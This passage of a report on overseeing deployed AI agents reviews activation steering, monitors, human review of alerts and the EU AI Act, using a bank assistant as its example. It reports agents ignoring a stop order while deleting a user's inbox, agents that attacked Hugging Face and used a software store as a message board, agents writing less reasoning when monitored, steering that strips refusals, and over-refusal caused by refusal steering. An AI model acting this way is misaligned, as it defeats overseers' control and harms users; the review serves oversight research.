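Researchers have tried to make steering less abrupt. The overview in *GAPS* (2026) describes methods that scale the steering strength with a probe's output. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) uses a classifier to decide whether a prompt concerns shutting the model down. If it does, the software tries up to five strengths and uses the smallest that changes the response enough. This is a sensible rule for an operator, although the model is tiny and each trial takes extra computing.

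The monitor can use a different direction from the one the host adds. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) used one direction to recognise harmful prompts and another to make the model refuse. To find the refusal direction, they paired 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a helpful answer. They then took the direction of greatest variation in the resulting activations, a common alternative to subtracting averages. If a prompt's activations passed a threshold on the first direction, the software added the refusal direction at every later step.

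The tests covered seven open models, using 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Steering without a condition made the models refuse harmless prompts as well, including a request to name two countries that use the euro. Conditional steering did much better, as the results for three of the models show.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after (per cent) | Harmless prompts refused, before and after (per cent) |
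|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 → 90.7 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 → 86.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 → 83.3 | 1.0 → 2.4 |

Even a small rise in wrongful refusals would affect many sessions, because harmless sessions are far more common than harmful ones. An increase of 1.4 percentage points, like Hermes 2 Pro's, would mean about 14,000 extra refusals a day across the bank's 999,900 harmless sessions.

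Reversing the comparison makes a model refuse everything outside one subject, which a bank might want for an assistant that should discuss only banking. The method also worked on kinds of prompt that Lee and colleagues had not used to set it up. It worked best when the permitted subject was very different from the others, so a bank might struggle to make its assistant explain savings accounts but refuse to recommend investments.

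### Experiments on tone and persona

Most steering experiments change how a model presents itself or whether it agrees to answer. The broadest is *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, which circulated in 2025 and appeared in *Science* in February 2026. The researchers looked for 512 concepts in open models including Llama and DeepSeek. The concepts fell into five classes: fears, moods, kinds of expert, favourite places and personas (MIT News, *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*). To find "conspiracy theorist", the researchers trained an algorithm on 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 on other subjects. When they strengthened the pattern it found, a model explained a famous photograph of the Earth as a conspiracy theorist would.

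UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that finding and steering a concept required less than a minute on one GPU and fewer than 500 examples. Larger and newer models were easier to steer. The same method made models less likely to refuse requests, and one then gave instructions for using cocaine. An operator that allows steering therefore has to control who can set the steering directions at least as strictly as who can write the assistant's instructions.

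Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits such as malice, excessive agreeableness and a tendency to make things up. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Steering at the Source*. Researchers write five pairs of instructions, one in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it, and ask the model 20 questions under each instruction, which produces 200 answers. They get the vector by subtracting the average activations for the discouraging instructions from the average for the encouraging ones. A host can then add the vector to the model's activations to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to weaken the trait.

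In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents a model's persona as a whole. They had three open models play 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, and subtracted the average activations for those roles from the average for the model acting as its normal assistant. Steering the models away from the assistant end of this direction made them more likely to take on other identities. For example, when Qwen 3 32B was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

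The models also drifted along this axis without steering. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing, and moved away when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The further a model moved, the more often it answered a harmful request in the next turn, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Playing an angel moved a model about as far from the assistant end as playing a demon, but was less dangerous.

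To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used capping. Their axis points towards the behaviour they want, so they set a floor instead of a ceiling:

h' = h − min(h · v − τ, 0)v

Capping had to cover more than one layer, and the best settings capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 prompts that used a persona to get past the models' safeguards, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent. Scores did not fall on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

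This is the most encouraging result for operators, with some reservations. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same tests, which tends to make them look better than they are. Without capping, such prompts succeeded between 65 and 89 per cent of the time, so after a 60 per cent reduction, between a quarter and just over a third would still succeed. The researchers also set the floor near the average for ordinary assistant answers, which suggests that capping slightly alters many of those too. A bank assistant handles mostly short practical requests that cause little drift, so capping would rarely have much to correct. It would probably help more in a service whose users confide in the model.

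In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used role vectors from Lu's library to make two models agree less with users' opinions on philosophy. On average, the sceptic, judge and devil's advocate vectors had 68 per cent of the effect of a purpose-built vector on Gemma 2 27B and 98 per cent on Qwen 3 32B. In a small check, Qwen still gave the correct answer on all 16 factual claims when steered with the sceptic and judge vectors. A vector can therefore be useful for a purpose its makers did not have in mind, though the researchers still needed examples of agreement to set its strength.

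### Experiments on the reasoning itself

There is much less evidence that steering can correct a model's reasoning about a task. The best-known demonstration is by Goodfire, which trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from 3 billion tokens of Kimi K2 Thinking. Its engineers can turn individual features up or down while the model generates its chain of thought. This shows that live steering is technically possible in a model with a trillion weights. But Goodfire has published only examples and does not report how the steering works, how often it changes an answer, or whether the changed answers are better.

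Prompting can affect a model's reasoning as well as its outputs, so Goodfire overstates the case when it writes that prompting generally affects outputs but not underlying reasoning. OpenAI's agents, for example, wrote much less reasoning when their prompt mentioned a monitor.

The *Science* study includes one practical task, translating Python into C++, and steering improved the models' performance on it. This goes beyond changing tone, but pushing a model towards writing in another programming language is still different from showing it a mistake in its logic.

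GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, and made it much better at mathematics. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to steering the activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the activations at that moment. The small model had often got stuck repeating itself. Astra wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, used them to find a direction for looping, and pushed the model away from it. These pairs worked substantially better for this than the model's own attempts at problems.

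Loops matter to operators because users sometimes interrupt Claude Code when it is stuck. But freeing a model from a loop lets it finish its reasoning and doesn't change what it concludes. Anthropic's edit to a planned rhyme and the direction for correct answers in *The Confidence Manifold* are a little closer to correcting a mistake, since both changed what the model answered. Nobody seems to have shown that steering can make an agent that has misread £50 as £500 reread the amount correctly. An operator can tell the agent in a sentence which number is wrong, but a single direction for "be more careful" doesn't contain that information.

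### Prompting often works better

Prompting outperformed two steering methods on AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and Arora (2025). The benchmark scores methods from 0 to 2 on whether they can bring a given concept into a model's answers while keeping the answers fluent and still following the user's instructions. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, compared with 0.239 for steering with a difference of averages and 0.165 for steering with features from a sparse autoencoder. Stronger steering also made the models worse at following instructions.

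Part of the gap may come from poorly chosen features. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used examples to select and label features in *Steering LLMs?*, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark. This strengthens the case for sparse autoencoders, but choosing features this way removes their advantage of not needing labelled examples.

A better reply is that AxBench measures something prompting is naturally good at, while operators care more about cases where instructions fail. When Lee and colleagues restricted models to one subject, conditional steering worked better than an instruction in most categories. An email that tells the assistant to ignore its instructions doesn't stop the host from adding a steering vector, although the email's effect might still outweigh the vector's.

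Steering and prompting can also work together. *FleetPilot* (2026) uses steering to adapt answers to individual users and also keeps relevant text about the user in the prompt. Even so, a bank should try an instruction first, because it can do that on a rented model and its staff can read the instruction. *REACT* gives some support for this, since replacing a single token worked almost as well as changing activations.

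### Damage to other abilities

Strong steering makes a model's answers less coherent. Izawa and colleagues steered two small open models towards and away from six traits and had another model rate how coherent the answers were. Coherence fell in both directions, but sooner and faster when they strengthened a trait than when they suppressed it. This is slightly reassuring for operators, who would mostly be suppressing traits.

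A more worrying problem is that standard tests can easily miss the damage. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within 0.5 per cent for every trait except the tendency to make things up, even at strengths where the model's text had become incoherent. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, were slow to reflect the decline. Lu and colleagues used IFEval and a harder version of MMLU to show that capping does no harm. Their other two benchmarks partly answer this concern, since a model that can't write coherently is unlikely to work through mathematics problems. An operator should still read a sample of the steered answers.

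Other side effects are subtler than incoherence. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the other 66 in three open models, a total of 4,422 possible side effects per model. Side effects were widespread and often lopsided. For example, strengthening behaviour A could also strengthen B, while strengthening B suppressed A. Steering could also interfere with monitoring by making a model less open about what influenced it. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), researchers deliberately steered Qwen3-8B towards rationalising its choices in coding tasks. The model disclosed what had influenced it in only 63 per cent of cases, but in 92 to 100 per cent when a system prompt accompanied the steering. The loss of openness did not carry over to a second kind of task.

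This objection has two good answers. One is to steer a smaller part of the model. Izawa and colleagues found that just three attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, largely control persona in each of their models. Changing only those heads produced the desired trait with much less loss of coherence. The other is to predict the side effects of a direction before anyone uses it. *Forecasting Side Effects* offers a way to rank the likely ones and predict whether each behaviour will become stronger or weaker. The bank could use these forecasts to decide which of the 4,422 combinations to test first, but it would still need to run the tests.

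### Strengths that don't carry over

The same α can be too weak in one case and too strong in another. Ramp found three strengths that worked well for the concept of its own brand and reused them for every other concept. A strength that gently steered the model towards expense management could ruin its answers when the concept was 17th-century Dutch painting.

Differences between models are larger still. Kelkar and colleagues used a steering strength of 2,000 on Gemma and 200 on Qwen, and at 500 some vectors reduced Qwen to repeating phrases such as "the truth that is the truth". Vectors for a scientist and a contrarian reduced agreement on both models, but Gemma had to be steered towards the role and Qwen away from it. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect on Gemma, but on Qwen they also reduced agreement on average, so some of the apparent effect there may come simply from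 disturbing the model. An operator therefore needs to compare steering vectors with random ones here too.

The effect of steering also varies by input. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it helps some inputs and harms others, and that a fixed choice of layers can overturn an answer that was already correct. The paper studies choosing the layers separately for each input, using yes-or-no questions about 135 personality traits, which are very different from an agent's tasks.

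Capping handles this problem best, because it takes its limit from the model's normal range and sets the size of the push by how far the activations have strayed. But Hewitt's results in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) are a reason to be careful even with capping. He trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, and a pair of vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated one. Pushing further along a direction therefore doesn't always produce more of the same behaviour, and two safety measures that work separately could have unexpected effects together.

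Hewitt trained his vectors to have these properties, but a vector from averaged examples is much less likely to have them. The bank therefore has to test the whole range of strengths that the cap might use, because a cap applies a different strength at almost every token.

### Models that push back

A model may also undo the steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B towards an irrelevant subject, such as body positions, while it answered a mathematics question. The model sometimes corrected itself partway through and returned to the question. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the model monitors its own consistency, and point to features that seem to respond when it goes off topic.

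If a model recovered in the same way after an operator steered it away from fraud, the intervention could wear off within a few sentences. The experiment doesn't show that this would happen, because it tested only harmless distractions. These obviously conflict with the user's question, while steering towards honesty might not conflict with anything. A model that recovers from steering also may not be able to report that it was steered. The models that Napa, Singh and colleagues tested could barely detect edits to the text of their reasoning, even though they could read that text.

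An operator can respond to resistance by steering at every token and at several layers, so that later layers are less able to restore the original activations. Such resistance might be one reason Lu and colleagues needed to cap activations in 8 or 16 layers to get a useful effect, though they don't test that explanation. Some resistance is also useful, since it would make the model harder for an attacker to steer.

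### No known use for live oversight

There is no public evidence that any operator steers activations to oversee a model in live service. The live systems at Google and Rakuten read activations but don't change them. Goodfire's work on Kimi K2 Thinking is a demonstration, and the steering in vLLM Hook comes with sample code but no reported customers.

The uses of steering closest to real-time operator oversight have other purposes. In May 2024 Anthropic demonstrated its interpretability research by letting the public talk for about a day to a version of Claude steered to be preoccupied with the Golden Gate Bridge. Ramp built its system, Steer, for experimentation. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* calls the project a playground, though it also describes the technique as production-ready. Alias Robotics' *Steering* advertises a commercial service that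 uses steering to stop models from refusing offensive security work.

A developer could steer a closed model without telling anyone, and its customers could not detect this from the text they receive. The lack of public examples is therefore weak evidence about what developers do. It is better evidence that operators such as banks don't steer models, because they would have to run an open model, modify the serving software and accept all the uncertainties above, when they could much more easily give the model an instruction or hold a payment.

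### Why a good detector can be a bad control

A probe that detects a concept accurately can still steer poorly. In AxBench, a linear probe detected concepts with an AUROC of 0.940, but steering with the same probe's direction scored only 0.098 out of 2, less than half the score of a simple difference of averages. A bank with an accurate probe for false reports therefore cannot assume that pushing the activations against the probe's direction will prevent them.

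A direction that works for detecting a problem may not work for steering against it, because a detector needs only a sign that reliably accompanies the problem. If the assistant became unusually apologetic whenever it made a false report, a probe for apologies would detect false reports very well, but steering against the probe's direction would remove the apology and leave the false report.

Steering against a probe also makes that probe unreliable as a test of the steering. Suppose the bank's alarm goes off when the projection on v exceeds 1.8. Once the host caps that projection at 1.5, a probe that reads the activations after the cap can never set off the alarm, even if the assistant is still making false reports. The bank could mistake the lack of alarms for success. To find out whether the steering worked, it needs evidence that doesn't come from the capped activations, and in this case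 the payment system's own records would be enough.

Mistakes also do more harm in steering than in monitoring. A false alarm from a monitor takes up some of a reviewer's time, but one that triggers steering alters work that was sound. The bank's probe flags 95 harmful sessions and 9,999 harmless ones each day. If steering corrected half of the harmful sessions and spoiled 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it would correct about 47 and spoil about 100.

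Before steering a live agent, the bank would therefore have to test the exact direction, layers and range of strengths on whole tasks, including many in which nothing is wrong. Until it has those results, it can use the same alarm to hold the payment, which briefly delays an innocent customer but does not change the model's reasoning.

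## Giving human reviewers enough time and information to decide

In an essay on military AI for the Italian edition of *MIT Technology Review*, the neuroscientist Maoz (2026) argues that a "human in the loop" adds little safety if that person can't tell what the AI system is pursuing. Companies often answer doubts about a system by promising that a person will approve its important actions, a protection Maoz calls an illusion. He wants interpretability research to show reviewers what the system is pursuing.

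The opposing view is that a language model is an engineered system, so overseers should measure what it does under realistic conditions and treat any account of its intentions as a hypothesis. A naval officer who launches a missile doesn't need to understand its guidance software, but does need to know how often and in what conditions it fails.

At the bank, the second view works better for judging a single message. If the assistant tells a customer that her transfer went through, the payment system's records show whether that is true, whatever the assistant's purpose. Maoz's point matters more when a reviewer has to decide whether to let the agent continue. OpenAI's responders saw agents using a software store as a message board but didn't understand what it meant, so they let the run continue. An error rate from earlier tests would not have helped them much, especially since models may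 behave differently when they detect a test. A reviewer therefore needs records to judge the action, along with some evidence of its purpose to decide whether the run should go on. But Maoz's remedy assumes that people make better decisions when they can see more of a model's reasoning, and experiments only partly support this.

### From a cue to an action

Gaube and colleagues divide review into five steps. A cue to the problem must be available, the reviewer must notice it, interpret it correctly and be able to act, and an effective intervention must still be possible. If each step independently succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the whole review would succeed only 59 per cent of the time.

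Interpretability tools help with the first three steps, and each can also get in the way.

| Output | Where it helps | How it can mislead a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | Interpreting: it may show where an error began | It can be too long to read, or plausible but incomplete |
| Summary of the reasoning | Noticing: it is short | It may leave out the cue |
| Probe score | Making a cue available that the text lacks | A score of 0.93 doesn't say what is wrong |
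| Readable rules, as in GAVEL | Noticing and interpreting: they point to particular words | Two unrelated requests can trigger one rule |
| Explanation from a natural language autoencoder | Interpreting: it suggests what to check | It may be false, and it takes time to read |

None of these outputs gives the reviewer the authority or the means to stop a payment. Both depend on the harness and the bank's rules.

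### Where reviewers go wrong

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed 36 people through these steps as they completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that passing those checks did not guarantee correct code.

| How far the participant got | Cases, of 71 |
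|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39 per cent. Most failures came early, among people who checked the code but checked the wrong thing. In one task, the billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. An alert specifying what to test would probably have helped these participants more than one that read "please review".

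The reviewers' confidence was a poor guide to whether the defect remained. In 34 of the 43 cases where it did, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that more time leads to better review. The success rate varied from 8 to 75 per cent between tasks, so the overall rate would change with a different set of defects.

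### Whether visible reasoning helps

Reading a model's reasoning can work well when the reasoning is short and contains the error. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people the same problems with the reasoning laid out in six formats, and planted errors in some of it. With a plain chain of thought, people located 95.5 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 7.7 per cent of correct reasoning. With a format that states a plan and then carries it out, they located 57.1 per cent and wrongly flagged 19.2 per cent, although more people preferred this format overall.

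A bank that chooses a display by asking its reviewers which one they like could therefore choose badly. The exact percentages are less reliable, because each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, and the gap in false alarms may reflect only three or four cases. The reasoning was also only about four steps long, whereas an agent's record can contain hundreds of steps.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied longer records from a web-browsing agent. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

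The researchers then tried other displays. People recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between displays. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. A final version linked the list to the full record. Accuracy was 77 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the ordinary display, and people who found an error did so in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. With only twelve people in each study, the small gain in accuracy could be due to chance. The rise in false confidence was larger and more worrying, because a confident reviewer has little reason to look again.

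People can also be less critical of a model's reasoning when they agree with its answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust followed their agreement even when the reasoning was flawed, and that omissions were the hardest errors to detect. This is a problem for the bank because false reports often mislead by omission. Every sentence in the assistant's account may be accurate, yet the account may leave out the payment system's error message.

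### Scores and approvals

A score is quicker to read than a chain of thought, but it can change decisions for the worse. In 2019, Green and Chen asked people to predict the risk posed by criminal defendants awaiting trial, some with a risk score and some without. According to *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), people who had the score were more likely to predict a higher risk of reoffending for black defendants. Gaube and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that human oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases. A bank that adds probe scores to its alerts should therefore compare reviewers' decisions with and without the scores, both overall and for different groups of customers.

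Scores don't always have this effect. *Better Together?* (2025), a field trial in child protection, gave staff a risk score for some of the children referred to them and withheld it for others. It reports that the tool reduced racial disparities among children with low scores. Trained staff working on real cases also resemble a bank's reviewers more than paid participants in an online experiment do.

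Requiring a person to approve every action does not guarantee good oversight either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve each action still allowed 40 per cent of the seven. They spent 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome. Excluding it lowers the figure to 32 per cent, but the actions still counted include reading private messages and deleting an old work file.

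Another group set rules in advance for categories such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" 81 per cent of the time, then approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the 40 per cent figure. No real money was at stake, which probably made everyone less careful. Even so, choosing "ask" seems to delay decisions more than it improves them.

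### When oversight wears down the overseer

Most of these experiments observed people over a single session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problems get worse with time because using AI agents weakens the skills a reviewer needs. They build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". When a machine does the routine work, its operators get less practice and know less about the current situation, so they are least prepared in the rare cases that need them.

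Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that found that people who use AI for long periods lose skills and think less critically. They also cite research that found that experienced programmers often assume that an agent will follow its stated plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Reviewers who face constant approval requests develop approval fatigue and stop reading the requests closely. If a developer then trains the model on those approvals, the model may learn to produce whatever tired reviewers accept.

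The evidence is stronger for automation in general than for the oversight of agents. Some of it comes from programmers' own reports, and one study measured brain activity while people wrote essays with a language model, a very different task from checking payments. Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because someone must authorise an agent's actions, while a search engine only returns results. That difference is real, but people do adapt to some extent. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 28 per cent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing their results. It is unknown how quickly the reviewers of a bank's assistant would lose or gain skill.

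Many of the proposed remedies are easy enough to try anyway. Reviewers can write down their own judgment before they see the AI's output, so that they don't anchor on it. They can take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. The bank can prevent anyone who gains from an approval from granting it, and stop rewarding reviewers for speed.

The bank can also plant known errors, called canaries, among the real alerts. Adding ten a day to 190 real alerts would increase the team's work by about 5 per cent. After 20 working days the bank would have 200 results, enough to estimate the team's detection rate to within about six or seven percentage points. For a single reviewer who saw 33 canaries, the margin would be around 16 points, too wide to judge that person's work fairly. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance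 and that managers may use it for other purposes.

Canaries may also keep reviewers alert, but probably not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the bank should rely on canaries mainly for measurement.

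### How many reviewers the bank needs

The bank's two monitors together leave about 190 alerts a day. At 10 minutes each, these take

190 × 10 / 60 ≈ 32 hours

If a reviewer has six productive hours a day, the bank needs six reviewers on duty each day. That requires a staff of at least nine if each works five days a week, and more to cover holidays. Without the second monitor, the probe's 10,094 alerts would keep about 280 reviewers busy every day.

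Ten minutes is not much time, because twenty explanations from a natural language autoencoder would take nine of them. At 15 minutes per alert, the bank needs eight reviewers a day. At two minutes it would need only two, but they would have little time to check anything against the payment records. Reviewers also make mistakes. About 90 of the 190 alerts are real, so if reviewers recognise 80 per cent of those, they release 18 harmful cases a day.

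Six reviewers can get through the day's alerts, but not promptly. Over 24 hours, an alert arrives about every seven and a half minutes. If reviews take 10 minutes on average, a single reviewer on duty would fall steadily behind. The table assumes that alerts arrive at random and that review times vary widely around that 10-minute average.

| Reviewers on duty at all times | Average wait before review starts | Reviewers needed per day |
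|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grows without limit | 4 |
| 2 | 8 minutes | 8 |
| 3 | 1 minute | 12 |

With three reviewers on duty, the average decision still comes 11 minutes after the alert, which is fast enough when the harness is holding a rent payment.

### When harm takes seconds

No realistic number of reviewers is enough if the agent's action goes ahead while they are still reading. Suppose a transfer takes effect five seconds after the agent requests it, and the monitor takes two seconds to raise an alarm. A reviewer who is already looking at the screen has three seconds, which is enough to read about twelve words but leaves no time to act on them.

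War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, carries a prediction that people in military systems running at machine speed will improvise to keep up. They will bundle decisions together, defer too much to the AI's recommendations or change the system's settings without permission, leaving them with only an illusion of control. The prediction is about future wars, but Yan's participants averaged eight seconds per decision even without a deadline, which gives some reason to take it seriously. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reviewing actions in batches, but they mean related actions that form one piece of work, which a reviewer can understand together.

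A person's order to stop may also fail. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. The model receives instructions as text, and other text may counteract them. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) examined 1.53 million agent skills (reusable sets of instructions) and found that about 88,000 loosen human control, for instance by telling the agent to skip confirmation.

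Software outside the model therefore has to make the first decision about fast actions. The bank can have its payment system hold any transfer to a new payee, regardless of the assistant's instructions. If an action can neither wait nor be reversed, the bank has to decide beforehand whether the assistant may take it. A person can later review the rule and the cases it caught, and help repair any harm it failed to prevent. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) studies such repairs by having people compare what two agents did after causing harm, such as sending a spam email.

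### What a usable alert contains

Suppose the assistant has drafted a message telling a customer that her £500 transfer went through, and the monitors have flagged it. A reviewer could work with an alert like this one:

| Part | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The draft says that the transfer succeeded. The payment system rejected it one minute earlier for insufficient funds. Both records are attached. |
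| Uncertainty | About half of such alerts are real. Nobody has checked whether a later attempt succeeded. |
| Actions | Release the message, correct it, ask the customer, pause the assistant, or pass the case to a specialist. |
| Default | The message stays on hold. After 15 minutes, the customer receives a notice that the bank is checking the transfer. |

The reviewer sees the payment system's records first, because they don't depend on the assistant's account of its own work. The chain of thought and any explanation of the activations can be available through a link, for cases where the records leave doubt or the reviewer has to decide whether to trust the rest of the session. If the monitor also offers a verdict, the reviewer should see it only after recording a first judgment. Another option is to show advice selectively. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested a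 system that showed people a risk score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate than their own estimate.

"About half of such alerts are real" is more useful than a probe score of 0.93, which a reviewer could easily mistake for a 93 per cent chance of fraud. The bank has to keep updating this estimate from its own reviewed cases. The alert also lists what nobody has checked, because reviewers rarely notice what is missing. In the Microsoft study, participants valued the agent's list of assumptions and wanted to know what it had looked for but not found. Some also wanted to propose an alternative rather than only accept or reject the agent's suggestion, so the alert offers five actions.

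The default applies whenever reviewers are busy, asleep or unsure, so it may decide more cases than any one of them. With about 90 real alerts in 190, and assuming as before that a missed case costs £2,000 and a false alarm £4, releasing a payment whose alert goes unanswered would cost the bank about £950 on average, while holding it would cost about £2. The calculation changes when delay does harm, for example if a customer's rent is due within the hour. For those payments, the bank could move the alert to the front of the queue and call in a second reviewer before the deadline.

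## Keeping records and assigning responsibility

OpenAI's staff had an alert about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, but let the run continue. Accountability therefore needs more than detection. Someone must record what the monitors showed and what the staff knew at the time. A person or body must have the power and the duty to act, and someone who did not make the decision must be able to examine it afterwards. METR and Redwood Research did this after the attack, spending six days on site at OpenAI according to Henry, but they depended on the company's cooperation.

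Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to the common description of those agents as "going rogue" because the phrase treats their autonomy as the cause of the breach and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made it possible. The same reasoning applies to a bank whose assistant can move customers' money, since the bank connected the assistant to the payment system.

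### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes parts of this a legal duty, but only for high-risk systems. These are AI systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, law enforcement and assessing creditworthiness, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

An assistant that moves money into a savings pot is probably in neither group. It would fall under Annex III if the bank let it decide who gets an overdraft. The bank's fraud monitor is probably outside as well, because the entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Running an open-weight model doesn't avoid the duties, since the Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk ones (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

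The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that took effect six days earlier, postponed them. *Article 26* and Articles 12, 13 and 14 will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028.

In the Act's vocabulary, the operator is the deployer, and the provider is whoever develops the system or puts its own name on it.

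| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | How close it comes to the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that records relevant events automatically | Doesn't mention it |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions covering accuracy, known limits, oversight measures and how to read the logs | Information that helps explain an output, "where applicable" |
| 14 | Provider, with measures for the deployer to carry out | Overseers who can understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override outputs and stop the system | Overseers take account of whatever interpretation tools are available |
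| 26 | Deployer | Competent overseers with authority; monitoring; suspending use and reporting when a risk appears; keeping logs | Only logs that the deployer controls |

Article 12 requires the system to log events that help to identify risks, support the provider's monitoring after sale and let the deployer monitor its operation. But the Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for a bank that uses a language model to assess loans, although a record of who verified the result would be just as useful to an investigator there.

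### Whether the Act requires access to reasoning

None of the four articles requires anyone to read a chain of thought or record activations. A bank could satisfy them with good test results, staff who know the system's weaknesses, its own payment records and a reliable way to stop the system.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively and detect anomalies in it. On a stricter reading, the provider might have to give them access to the model's reasoning if they could detect a serious kind of failure only there. That reading is arguable, but the article requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", and a provider could instead restrict the system to tasks whose results the deployer can check.

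Article 25 requires a company that builds a high-risk system on another company's model to agree in writing with its supplier on the information and technical access it needs to comply. If the bank offered a lending assistant under its own name, it would be the provider and could cite this duty when asking the developer for probe scores or archived reasoning. It would not automatically get them, because the article also protects trade secrets.

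The Act is right not to require activations at this stage. Such a duty would make operators buy evidence that is still hard to interpret, and even a perfect account of how a model assessed a loan would not settle whether the bank should have let it. The rule on logs is a bigger weakness. Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, but only those under their control, so a bank that rents a closed model has no duty to keep raw reasoning it never receives. (Financial institutions keep their logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.)

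The EU AI Act's reporting duties also leave gaps. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Of these, only harm to property or the environment could plausibly fit the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. One customer's late rent would presumably not count as a serious incident.

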